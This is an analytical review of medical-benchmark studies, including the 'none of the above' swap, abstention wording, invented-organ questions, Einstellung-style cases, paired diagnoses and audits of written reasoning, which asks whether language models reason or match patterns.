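Because each model answered the same questions twice, Bedi and colleagues used the McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. The test counts how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right, and ignores questions where the result didn't change. If the swap made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one.

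DeepSeek-R1 had six fewer correct answers after the swap, so b − c = 6, but the paper doesn't give b and c separately. If the model lost six questions and gained none, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it lost seven and gained one, the chance is 2 × 9/256, or 0.070, which is above the threshold. In a common approximate version of the test, the result is significant with one gain but not with two. The paper describes DeepSeek-R1's decline as statistically significant, which may be correct, but whether it is depends on one or two questions.

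The results for the other five models are much firmer. Llama 3.3 70B got 13 of the original questions wrong, so at most 13 of its answers could have changed from wrong to right. Even then, 39 would have changed from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. For o3-mini, the probability under the least favourable split is still only 0.013.

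### What a lower score implies

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, and a drop in score suggests pattern matching. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) repeats the argument and proposes the test as future work.

The premise is doubtful because the altered question requires more of the model. A model can answer the original question about the newborn by judging that reassurance is better than the other options, but to answer the altered one it must judge that every remaining option is wrong, not merely worse than reassurance. Many exam questions ask for the "most appropriate" next step, and removing the best option can make the second best a reasonable answer.

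Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the medical example of a question that asks which size of cannula to use and offers gauges 18, 20, 22 and 24. Removing the right size makes the next one along the logical choice. The Stanford clinician's check was meant to catch such cases, and 32 of 100 questions failed it, which suggests that they are common in MedQA. Some may have remained among the other 68, since the check relied on one person's judgement.

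The swap also makes questions harder for people. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer, a relative drop of 32%. The six models' relative drops ranged from 10% (DeepSeek-R1) to 47% (Llama 3.3 70B). The students' drop probably doesn't mean that they had just been matching patterns. But they answered different questions from the models, and Bedi and colleagues did not give the 68 questions to doctors, so nobody knows how large a drop would be normal.

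Another possible explanation is that models have learned to avoid "none of the above" because it is rarely right in exams. Tam and colleagues found that only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, contain such an option. They tested 28 models on the MMLU questions that seemed suitable for the swap. The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. Adding the option lowered scores only slightly when it was wrong, but the models usually failed to choose it when it was right.

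The option's wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 37.6% of the time when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% of the time when it stated that none of the options was correct, a difference that medical knowledge can't explain.

Tam and colleagues also tried to remove the bias against choosing "none of the above" by fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3 8B, on its own right and wrong answers to questions that included that option. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The model can't have learned many new facts from its own answers, so much of the original failure probably came from this bias. But when "none of the above" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Some of the improvement came from choosing the option more freely, not from better judgement about when it applied.

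A model that chose "none of the other answers" whenever it was confused would look robust in the Stanford test, which never offered that option as a wrong answer. This is a reason to also test models on questions where the option is wrong. *DialToM* (2026), a non-medical benchmark about predicting how conversations will develop, did this with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrongly chose "none of the above" about a tenth as often as they correctly chose it, so confusion did not explain their high scores.

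*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a third explanation, that models compare the options and pick the least bad one, whatever the instructions. The paper replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in MedMCQA and MMLU questions, and no model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked that option more than 48.5% of the time. Choosing the least bad treatment when all of them are wrong could harm a patient. But a model needs some medical knowledge to rank wrong treatments, so this behaviour isn't evidence that the knowledge is missing.

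The models' written reasoning could help decide between these explanations. If a model wrote that the baby's foot would correct itself but still chose a treatment, it had the knowledge and failed because of the format. Bedi and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning but published only the scores.

Removing all the options avoids the problem of adding one that models tend not to choose. *It is Too Many Options* (2025) did this with a set of paired questions called FreeMedQA, and the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B fell by an average of 39.4 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal made a similar comparison and also found a large fall. Marking free-text answers has its own faults, but they are different from those of replacing the correct answer. Together, the results are good evidence that older models' scores relied heavily on having the correct answer among the options, but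 they don't establish that the models were unable to reason.

### Seventeen models and three ways to decline

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap on a much larger scale. It tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *JAMA* Clinical Challenges. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, and the two OpenAI models answered 400. The study also varied the number of distractors, from one to all those in the original question.

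The results largely settle the objection that the Stanford study's 68 questions were too few. On MedQA questions with four distractors, GPT-4o scored 85.5% when the right answer was present and chose "none of the above" 51.0% of the time when it was absent. The Stanford figures for the same model were similar, at 85.3% and 48.5%.

GPT-5.2 did better, with 90.5% and 65.0%, but it did poorly on the *JAMA* cases, where the question is "What would you do next?" With three distractors, it picked the right answer 78.5% of the time when that answer was among the options. When the right answer was replaced, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 50.7% of the time and a wrong action the rest of the time. GPT-4o chose "none of the above" only 29.8% of the time, a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

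Two features of the study may make these scores too low. The main results come from prompts that asked for an answer in a single token (a word or part of a word), with no written reasoning. Step-by-step prompting raised the models' average rate of choosing "none of the above" modestly, by 2.4 points on the *JAMA* cases and 8.5 on MedMCQA, but most of these models weren't trained to reason at length. Models with that training had held up best in the Stanford test.

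A second concern is that "none of the other answers" may not be the best answer to every altered question. Guo and colleagues don't report having a clinician check the altered questions, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine how close each distractor was to the right answer. If a case has two defensible next steps and the better one is removed, a doctor might well choose the other. The effect on MedQA is probably limited, because GPT-4o scored about the same on these unchecked questions as on the Stanford group's checked ones. It could be larger for the *JAMA* cases, where several actions are often reasonable.

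Models abstained less often when there were more distractors. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 83.8% of the time against one wrong option, 63.0% against two and 50.7% against three. Its accuracy with the right answer present fell much less, from 90.0% to 78.5%. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models increasingly avoid abstaining as the choices become noisier. But much of the decline could come simply from having more wrong options to choose from. If each had the same independent chance of misleading the model, a rate of 83.8% against one would become 0.838³, or about 59%, against three, leaving only about eight points of the decline that need another explanation.

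The researchers then changed the wording of the option. On the same *JAMA* cases, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, but "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. Averaged over all 17 models, the three wordings ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks. When there was only one wrong option, the models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

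Guo and colleagues suggest that models become less willing to abstain as the wording gives them less authority. A simpler possibility is that the three options mean different things. "None of the above" is true whenever the right answer is missing, but "I don't know" is true only if the model doesn't know. A model that knew the right treatment but couldn't find it on the list would have no accurate option when offered "I don't know". It should still prefer that to a treatment it believes is wrong, so the low abstention rates are a safety problem under either explanation.

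In a further test, the researchers told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. These instructions removed most of the ambiguity, but the models still almost never chose "I don't know". On the *JAMA* cases, they chose it 5% of the time on average and chose a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on every benchmark.

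The paper also warns that just adding "I don't know" can increase wrong answers. With step-by-step prompting, wrong answers from four small models rose by 10 to 30 points on MedQA and MedMCQA. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weak. On the *JAMA* cases, its wrong answers rose by 3% without written reasoning and fell by 6% with it. On MedQA, they fell by 2% without written reasoning and rose by 7% with it. The smaller of these changes could easily be noise in a sample of 400.

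### Does the humility deficit grow with size?

Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as its accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when the right answer is absent. GPT-5.2's deficit on the *JAMA* cases is 78.5 − 50.7, or 27.8 points. They report that the deficit grows with model size, and conclude that scaling alone won't make models reliable. The table applies the definition to their *JAMA* results with three distractors, for the smallest and largest model of each open family and the two OpenAI models.

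| Model | Accuracy, answer present | "None of the above", answer absent | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.7% | 12.9% | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 21.0% | 40.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
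| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

The deficit is larger in the biggest Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 models than in the smallest. In the newer Qwen 3 family it barely changes with size, although the largest model has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-5.2's deficit is almost 12 points smaller than GPT-4o's, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of those two models, so the comparison is better evidence about newer models than about larger ones. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but the paper's results contradict this, because GPT-5.2 had the highest rate on the *JAMA* cases.

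Some of the growth in the deficit comes from how it is calculated. A model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25% on both halves and has no deficit. Llama 3.2 1B is the "humblest" model in the table because it performs like a random guesser. As a model's medical accuracy rises, its deficit widens unless abstention rises just as fast. Gemma 3 27B has a deficit 16 points larger than Gemma 3 1B's, but it chose "none of the above" more than twice as often, which makes it safer for a patient whose correct treatment isn't on the list.

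The measure also doesn't penalize models for abstaining too much. The researchers offered "none of the above" only when the right answer was missing, so a model that chose it whenever it was offered would score 100% for abstention without losing accuracy. A fairer measure would also count wrong abstentions.

On the *JAMA* cases with three distractors, all 17 models found the right answer when it was present more often than they abstained when it was absent. Even the best model chose a wrong action about half the time when there was no right option. Guo and colleagues blame training on human feedback, which may reward models for agreeing with users and giving them something to act on. However, they tested only instruction-tuned models, so they couldn't compare them with versions without this training.

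### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Another approach keeps the correct answer but asks about material the model cannot have learned. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it. The models wrote 488 questions in all and also translated them into French.

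The tested models never saw the textbooks, so they should have scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing. They averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions scored 27% each.

To find out where the extra points came from, the researchers gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the four options without the question. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it also saw the question, so almost half of its advantage over guessing came from the options alone. Its written reasoning included exam tactics, such as choosing the most specific answer or the one that looked most "constructed". At other times it assumed that an invented disease would behave like a real autoimmune disorder, or made up facts about the best scan for it.

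Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex questions, and Griot and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical benchmarks. Results from two medically tuned models partly support this. Both beat the model they were built from on the English questions, even though no real medical training could have covered the organ, but neither did so on the French questions.

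A major limitation is that language models wrote the questions. They took the right answers from a textbook but made up the wrong ones, which may have left patterns in the wording that another language model can detect and a doctor can't. The physicians' low score therefore doesn't rule out such patterns. The researchers used two different models to write the questions so that the result wouldn't be specific to one, but any patterns common to both would remain.

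Models evidently can't do well on every set of invented questions by guessing, since they scored close to chance on Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's questions about fictional drugs and diseases without a knowledge graph. Their success on the Glianorex questions probably depends on cues in how the options were written, and human-written exams such as MedQA may contain fewer or different cues.

### Recognising that a question has no answer

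The best response to a question about the Glianorex would be that no such organ exists, but the four options didn't include that. The same four researchers had already published MetaMedQA, a test that allows this kind of response, in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025). Metacognition means awareness of what one knows and doesn't know. Griot and colleagues write in their later paper that models taking this test struggled to recognise when no option was correct and when a question couldn't be answered because information was missing.

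*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) ran the test's 1,373 questions on two later models, a small one and a much stronger one. Each model gave an answer, stated its confidence as a percentage and judged whether it needed more information.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
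| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, which counts against the idea that language models in general lack this ability. Its confidence was also a better guide to whether its answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-5.5 was more confident in the right one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 nano and 50% expected by chance.

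GPT-5.5 still missed about a third of the questions with no correct option and over 40% of the unanswerable ones, and its average confidence in its wrong answers remained high. A clinician could not safely treat a confident reply as proof that the question had an answer. Like the Stanford test and CLEAR, the two recognition rates don't measure how often a model rejects a question that does have a right answer. A hospital would need that figure too, since a model that declines too many answerable questions is of little use.

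## Questions where one detail should change the answer

Replacing the right option with "none of the other answers" doesn't change the patient's case. In other tests, researchers have written or edited familiar-looking cases so that one detail rules out the usual answer.

### The Einstellung effect

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with jugs of known sizes. They first solved five problems with one method, then got a similar-looking problem that needed another. Many said it had no solution, although people who had not done the first five solved it easily.

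Experts are prone to the effect too. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, showed 17 expert and 17 novice players a position with a familiar move that was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose that move. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it. In chess, the effect seems strong when the familiar solution is adequate and weak when it is plainly bad. The medical tests mostly resemble the blunder positions, because their familiar answer is wrong, not just second best.

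### A hundred questions with misleading cues

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke the effect in language models. Some questions combine a strong cue for one diagnosis with a fact that makes it impossible. Others describe a case where the usual test or treatment is not yet justified, and the right choice is to seek more information. The rest give a measurement near the cutoff at which doctors normally act, but for a patient to whom that cutoff doesn't apply (a pulse of 45 in an endurance athlete would be an example). At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate, so that errors would be less likely to come from missing knowledge.

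One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, has become less alert and has anencephaly, the absence of a brain. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, sets out the intended reasoning:

1. Blood thinners and reduced alertness suggest a bleed in the brain, for which the usual next step is a CT scan of the head.
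2. A bleed in the brain requires a brain.
3. This patient has no brain and therefore can't have a bleed in it.
4. The reduced alertness must have another cause, so the right choice is to obtain more clinical information.

GPT-4o got this question wrong. Its explanation was that a bleed remained possible because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal, but an abnormal recording is expected in a patient without a brain.

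The logic is valid, but the case is medically odd. Babies with anencephaly usually have some brainstem and rarely live more than a few days, and a patient with no brain at all could never have been alert. A doctor who read this in a chart might reasonably suspect a mistake. Kim and colleagues accept that their cases are unlikely in practice, and say they wanted to find faults in models' reasoning, not predict how well models would treat patients.

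Another question, about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, shows a fault more clearly. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best models available in December 2024 scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Each model's gap from the physicians was statistically significant. Several medically tuned models, including Medalpaca, scored close to zero because their replies went off topic. This is a serious fault, but it has little to do with relying on familiar solutions.

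### Confidence and the questions that doctors missed

To measure the models' confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to 10 days, and checked how often the answers agreed. They calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right half the time scores 0.25 if it is always 50% confident, but 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 if it is always 90% confident.

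By this measure even the best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were worse. However, the researchers turned off the models' randomness where they could, and a model with no randomness tends to repeat its answer even when another answer was nearly as likely. The result is good evidence that asking again would not have exposed many of the errors, but weaker evidence that the models would have said they were sure.

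On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians chose the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of these (at least 11 of its 15 runs) and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers instead. This is true of ambiguous questions, but a mistake in the answer key would make a good doctor and a good model both look reliably wrong, and the eight questions fit that pattern. The researchers reread them and found no systematic flaws, but they had written the questions themselves.

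### Newer models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues published their results in November 2025, when the models they had tested were already about a year old. Two months later, Shidara and colleagues reported that newer models had caught up with the physicians. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast were also statistically indistinguishable from the physicians. GPT-5.1 handled the amputated-limb question well, dismissing the reading as unreliable and basing treatment on the patient's condition. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, Claude was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five.

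Models trained to reason before answering did better than similar models without that training, and their confidence was generally a better guide to their accuracy. This is evidence that the earlier failures are not inherent to language models.

It is less clear that any model is better than the physicians. The published confidence interval for Claude, 73.8% to 76.3%, is far too narrow to account for the choice of questions. With only 100 questions, that choice alone adds about eight points of uncertainty in each direction. The physicians' interval, 55% to 75%, is wide because there were only five of them. The questions are also public, and Shidara and colleagues don't report checking whether the newer models had been trained on them.

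A more basic limitation is that mARC-QA has no control questions. Luchins could conclude that the familiar method caused his participants' failure because people who hadn't learned it solved the same problem. A comparable medical test would include each question with and without the misleading cue. Otherwise, a wrong answer may mean only that the question is hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet confirmed that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

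### Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

Paired cases come closer to a controlled experiment. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. They started with computer-generated patients for whom the true diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the details supporting the true diagnosis with details supporting the rival. This edit changes the facts of the case, unlike tests that insert a false statement into it.

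One pair of questions describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the expected diagnosis is another one. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the expected diagnosis is a clot in the lung. The model in this example answered "collapsed lung" both times.

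The main measure, the "bias trap rate", is how often a model that diagnoses the first case in a pair correctly gives the same diagnosis for the second. The other columns in this table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | First case right | Of these: switched correctly | Of these: kept the old diagnosis | Of these: gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
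| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more easily trapped, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the most first cases correctly but had high trap rates. The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude doesn't support this. Both switched to the right diagnosis 29% of the time, and Claude had a lower trap rate only because more of its errors were other wrong diagnoses.

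The low scores on the first cases are also a reason for caution, because the researchers deliberately chose patients with two almost equally likely diagnoses. A wrong answer will often be the rival diagnosis even if the model isn't fixated on anything. In the chest-pain example, a doctor would worry about a clot but would probably want a scan before choosing. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, which suggests that the expected answers are reasonable. But approving a diagnosis is easier than reaching it alone, and no physicians took the test, so there is no human trap rate for comparison.

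*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) has 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, written by a three-member medical team rather than a computer. The team wrote each case in the words of a patient or parent, and changed as few details as possible within a pair to alter the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 got the first case right in 77.4% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 82.0%. In those pairs, each model got the second case wrong about 26% of the time.

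These failures are not necessarily fixation. The paper defines fixation as keeping the old diagnosis, but its score counts any wrong answer to the second case. The second cases may also simply be harder. Detailed counts are available for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested with access to medical reference texts:

| GPT-4o's first answer | Pairs | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 155 | 61 (39%) |
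| Wrong | 62 | 26 (42%) |

The model failed the second case about equally often whether it had got the first one right or wrong. If the familiar diagnosis were misleading it, it should have failed more often when it had got the first one right. The benchmark doesn't show why models fail to tell two similar conditions apart, but it does show that a single score overstates how often they can, since GPT-5.4 got both cases right in only 57.6% of pairs.

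In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to find the decisive detail themselves by making the smallest realistic change to a MedQA question that would make a chosen wrong option correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) counted as successes, but the study's design is too weak to conclude much from this. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, so in many cases no small change may have been enough. Language models judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

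### Ignoring evidence and misreporting reasons

Chen and colleagues also examined what the models wrote before answering. In over 35% of the GPT-5 errors they analysed, the decisive detail never appeared in the written reasoning. In the others, GPT-5 mentioned it but gave it too little weight or explained it away.

Concluding from such errors that a model's reasoning is not genuine combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the answer ignores the evidence, and the second is that the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached that answer.

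Suppose a model recommends a CT scan for the patient without a brain and explains that blood thinners cause bleeding. The answer ignores the missing brain, and this kind of error could harm a patient, but the explanation may accurately describe the rule the model followed. Another model might correctly decline the scan because the brain is missing, yet write only that reduced alertness has many causes. That explanation could mislead a doctor who reads it to check the answer.

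Testing the first claim requires an edit that should change the answer, but it doesn't require the written reasoning. Testing the second claim requires a way to tell whether the reasoning affected the answer.

### An audit of written medical reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) audits 14 models on four sets of medical questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA, mainly to test the second claim. Most of the models are small. Nine are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two are small open models trained to reason at length, and the other three are GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

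The main result comes from a program that made three kinds of edit to the questions. It changed the patient's age or sex, negated a phrase ("reports" became "does not report"), or reversed a word for severity, such as "mild" to "severe". The model then answered the edited question from scratch, and the researchers recorded whether its reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed.

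In one example, the original question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the answer was acetazolamide. The program changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

The table shows the results for 10,615 edits across the 11 open models. The researchers had not saved the other three models' reasoning, so the figures don't cover them.

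| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the "chain-decoupling rate". The rate doesn't depend much on how they detected a mention. Their main method searched the reasoning for the new word or, if the edit negated something, for any negation. When a language model instead judged whether the reasoning had used the new detail, the rate was 74.3%.

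### What the clinicians found

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions to see whether the edits had changed the right answer. For 98.5% of the questions, neither thought the answer had clearly changed. But both thought it had stayed the same for only 60.4%, and at least one of them found most of the rest ambiguous. Some edits also damaged the question. One clinician rated 5.6% of the edited questions as invalid, and the other rated 26.9% as invalid.

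The original answer nearly always remained defensible, so a model was usually right to keep it, and the 72.9% is not an error rate. In the mountain sickness example, the model's explanation was wrong but its answer was reasonable, because acetazolamide also treats the chronic form and is still the best of the four options.

An explanation also doesn't need to mention every edit. Judging by the published figures for how often each kind of edit was possible, well over half of the edits changed only age or sex. If a question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, a sound explanation needn't say whether the patient is 30 or 75. A model might also process the new age, correctly treat it as irrelevant and leave it out of the explanation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect this. It would help to compare their results with how often the models mention the original age, sex or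 severity in unedited questions.

A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meditron 7B had the lowest, 25.6%, mostly because it changed its answer after about 61% of the edits. Its accuracy on the original questions was only 24%. Of the 75 changed answers the clinicians reviewed, both judged 10 (13.3%) to be clinically harmful.

The audit contains few facts that should change the answer, so it provides little evidence that models ignore such facts. MedEinst and MamaBench are better tests of that claim, despite their problems.

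### Damaging the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning without changing the question. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, changed a number, or inserted an irrelevant note, then had the model continue to an answer. If the answer depended on the reasoning, these edits should have lowered accuracy. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original accuracy. GPT-4o scored 85% before and after the edits.

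Much of the damage to the arguments was mild, however. Swapping two steps often leaves an argument intact, and changing a number matters only if the answer depends on it. The models could also still see the question, so they could repair the argument or start again. A model may therefore reach the same answer even if the original argument was useful.

A model's accuracy can stay stable even when many of its answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Cutting the reasoning short changed 20% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, while inserting an irrelevant note changed 3%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 17% and 1%. The missing reasoning evidently affected some answers, even though it had little effect on the overall score.

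In a third test, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points, in favour of answering directly. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 10.7 points lower. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of 95 models on real clinical text, suggests that such drops occur because errors build up over longer chains of thought. If that happened here, the reasoning these two models wrote did affect their answers, by making them worse.

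Xu and colleagues use the word "decorative" in their paper's title to describe reasoning that does not determine the final answer. They distinguish this from "unfaithful" reasoning, which also misdescribes how the model reached the answer, and they don't claim to have shown unfaithfulness. They add that decorative reasoning could still help a reader check an answer.

Even the narrower claim probably depends on the question. A model that has memorised which drug prevents mountain sickness can answer without reasoning, so damaging its explanation will have little effect on its answer. mARC-QA's questions were designed so that the first answer to come to mind is often wrong, and models trained to reason did better on them than their counterparts. The audit included only two such models, both small, and did not test them on questions of that kind.

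## Misleading and irrelevant statements in the patient's story

The paired cases in MedEinst and MamaBench differ in a fact that changes the right answer. Researchers can also add statements that don't change the right answer and check whether the model still gives that answer. Such statements would be common in a clinic, because real patients digress, contradict their own test results and repeat things they have read.

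### Five kinds of added material

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has been thirsty and passing a lot of urine for a month, and her fasting blood sugar was 11 mmol/L on two separate days. The diagnosis is diabetes, for which the cutoff is 7 mmol/L. None of these changes to her story should affect it:

| Kind of material | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark | Her neighbour has an overactive thyroid. |
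| Everyday wording | "I'm parched all the time and I keep running to the loo." |
| Emotional language | "I'm terrified, and I can't stop crying." |
| Contradiction | She insists that her sugar readings at home are always normal. |
| False medical claim | Guidelines now require a fasting sugar above 15 mmol/L to diagnose diabetes. |

The neighbour's thyroid, the everyday wording and the distress should not change a model's answer. The home readings are relevant, but two laboratory results outweigh them. The false guideline would change the answer if it were real, so rejecting it requires knowing the true cutoff.

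### Irrelevant remarks

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a benchmark that adds a clinically useless sentence to MedQA questions. GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a medical term from a wrong option. Some sentences use the term in a non-medical sense, such as a patient's zodiac sign being Cancer. Others say that someone other than the patient has the condition. One question describes a drowsy man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol, and the added sentence says that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the candy as support.

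Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 points, depending on the model and the type of remark. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, and general open models lost almost 11. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

Models may have learned some of this habit from exams. In another question, GPT-4o called a patient's joke about single-stranded DNA "a direct clue", while noting that the virus suggested by the joke doesn't typically cause the patient's illness. Exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason, so a test-taker could sensibly treat the joke as a clue. The same habit would be harmful in a clinic, where many details are irrelevant.

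*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of this test. A language model wrote eight remarks for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer. This is a simple automated search for questions a model will get wrong. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points, compared with 7 to 13 on MedDistractQA. In one case the added remark was about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells".

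The researchers also blocked four models from attending to the added sentence. Their average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the score on the unaltered questions, so that sentence had evidently kept the models from using knowledge they had. The study covers only open models, most of them small.

### Everyday wording, distress and contradiction

Everyday wording hardly affects the newest models' accuracy, at least when they receive all the facts at once. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including those of anxious patients, poorly educated patients and dialect speakers. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra diagnosed between 97.9% and 99.1% of the cases correctly, depending on the style. Claude Fable 5.2's lowest and highest scores were 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's were 96.7% and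 97.8%. With scores this high, the cases may have been too easy to expose a weakness. Every version also kept all the clinical facts, whereas a frightened patient might leave some out.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) compared the effects of everyday wording and false health claims on the accuracy of four small models, including GPT-4.1 nano, using 100 items from each of three datasets. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding a false health claim lowered it by 7.2 points, even though a note labelled the claim as unsupported.

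The contrast is much weaker on exam questions. Averaging the published MedQA scores gives a loss of 3.5 points for false claims and about 2 for everyday wording. More than half of the accuracy lost to false claims came from judging whether tweets were for or against Covid-19 vaccines, a task that takes little medical knowledge. A program matched the claims to the questions by shared words, so many of the claims added to MedQA questions were probably irrelevant.

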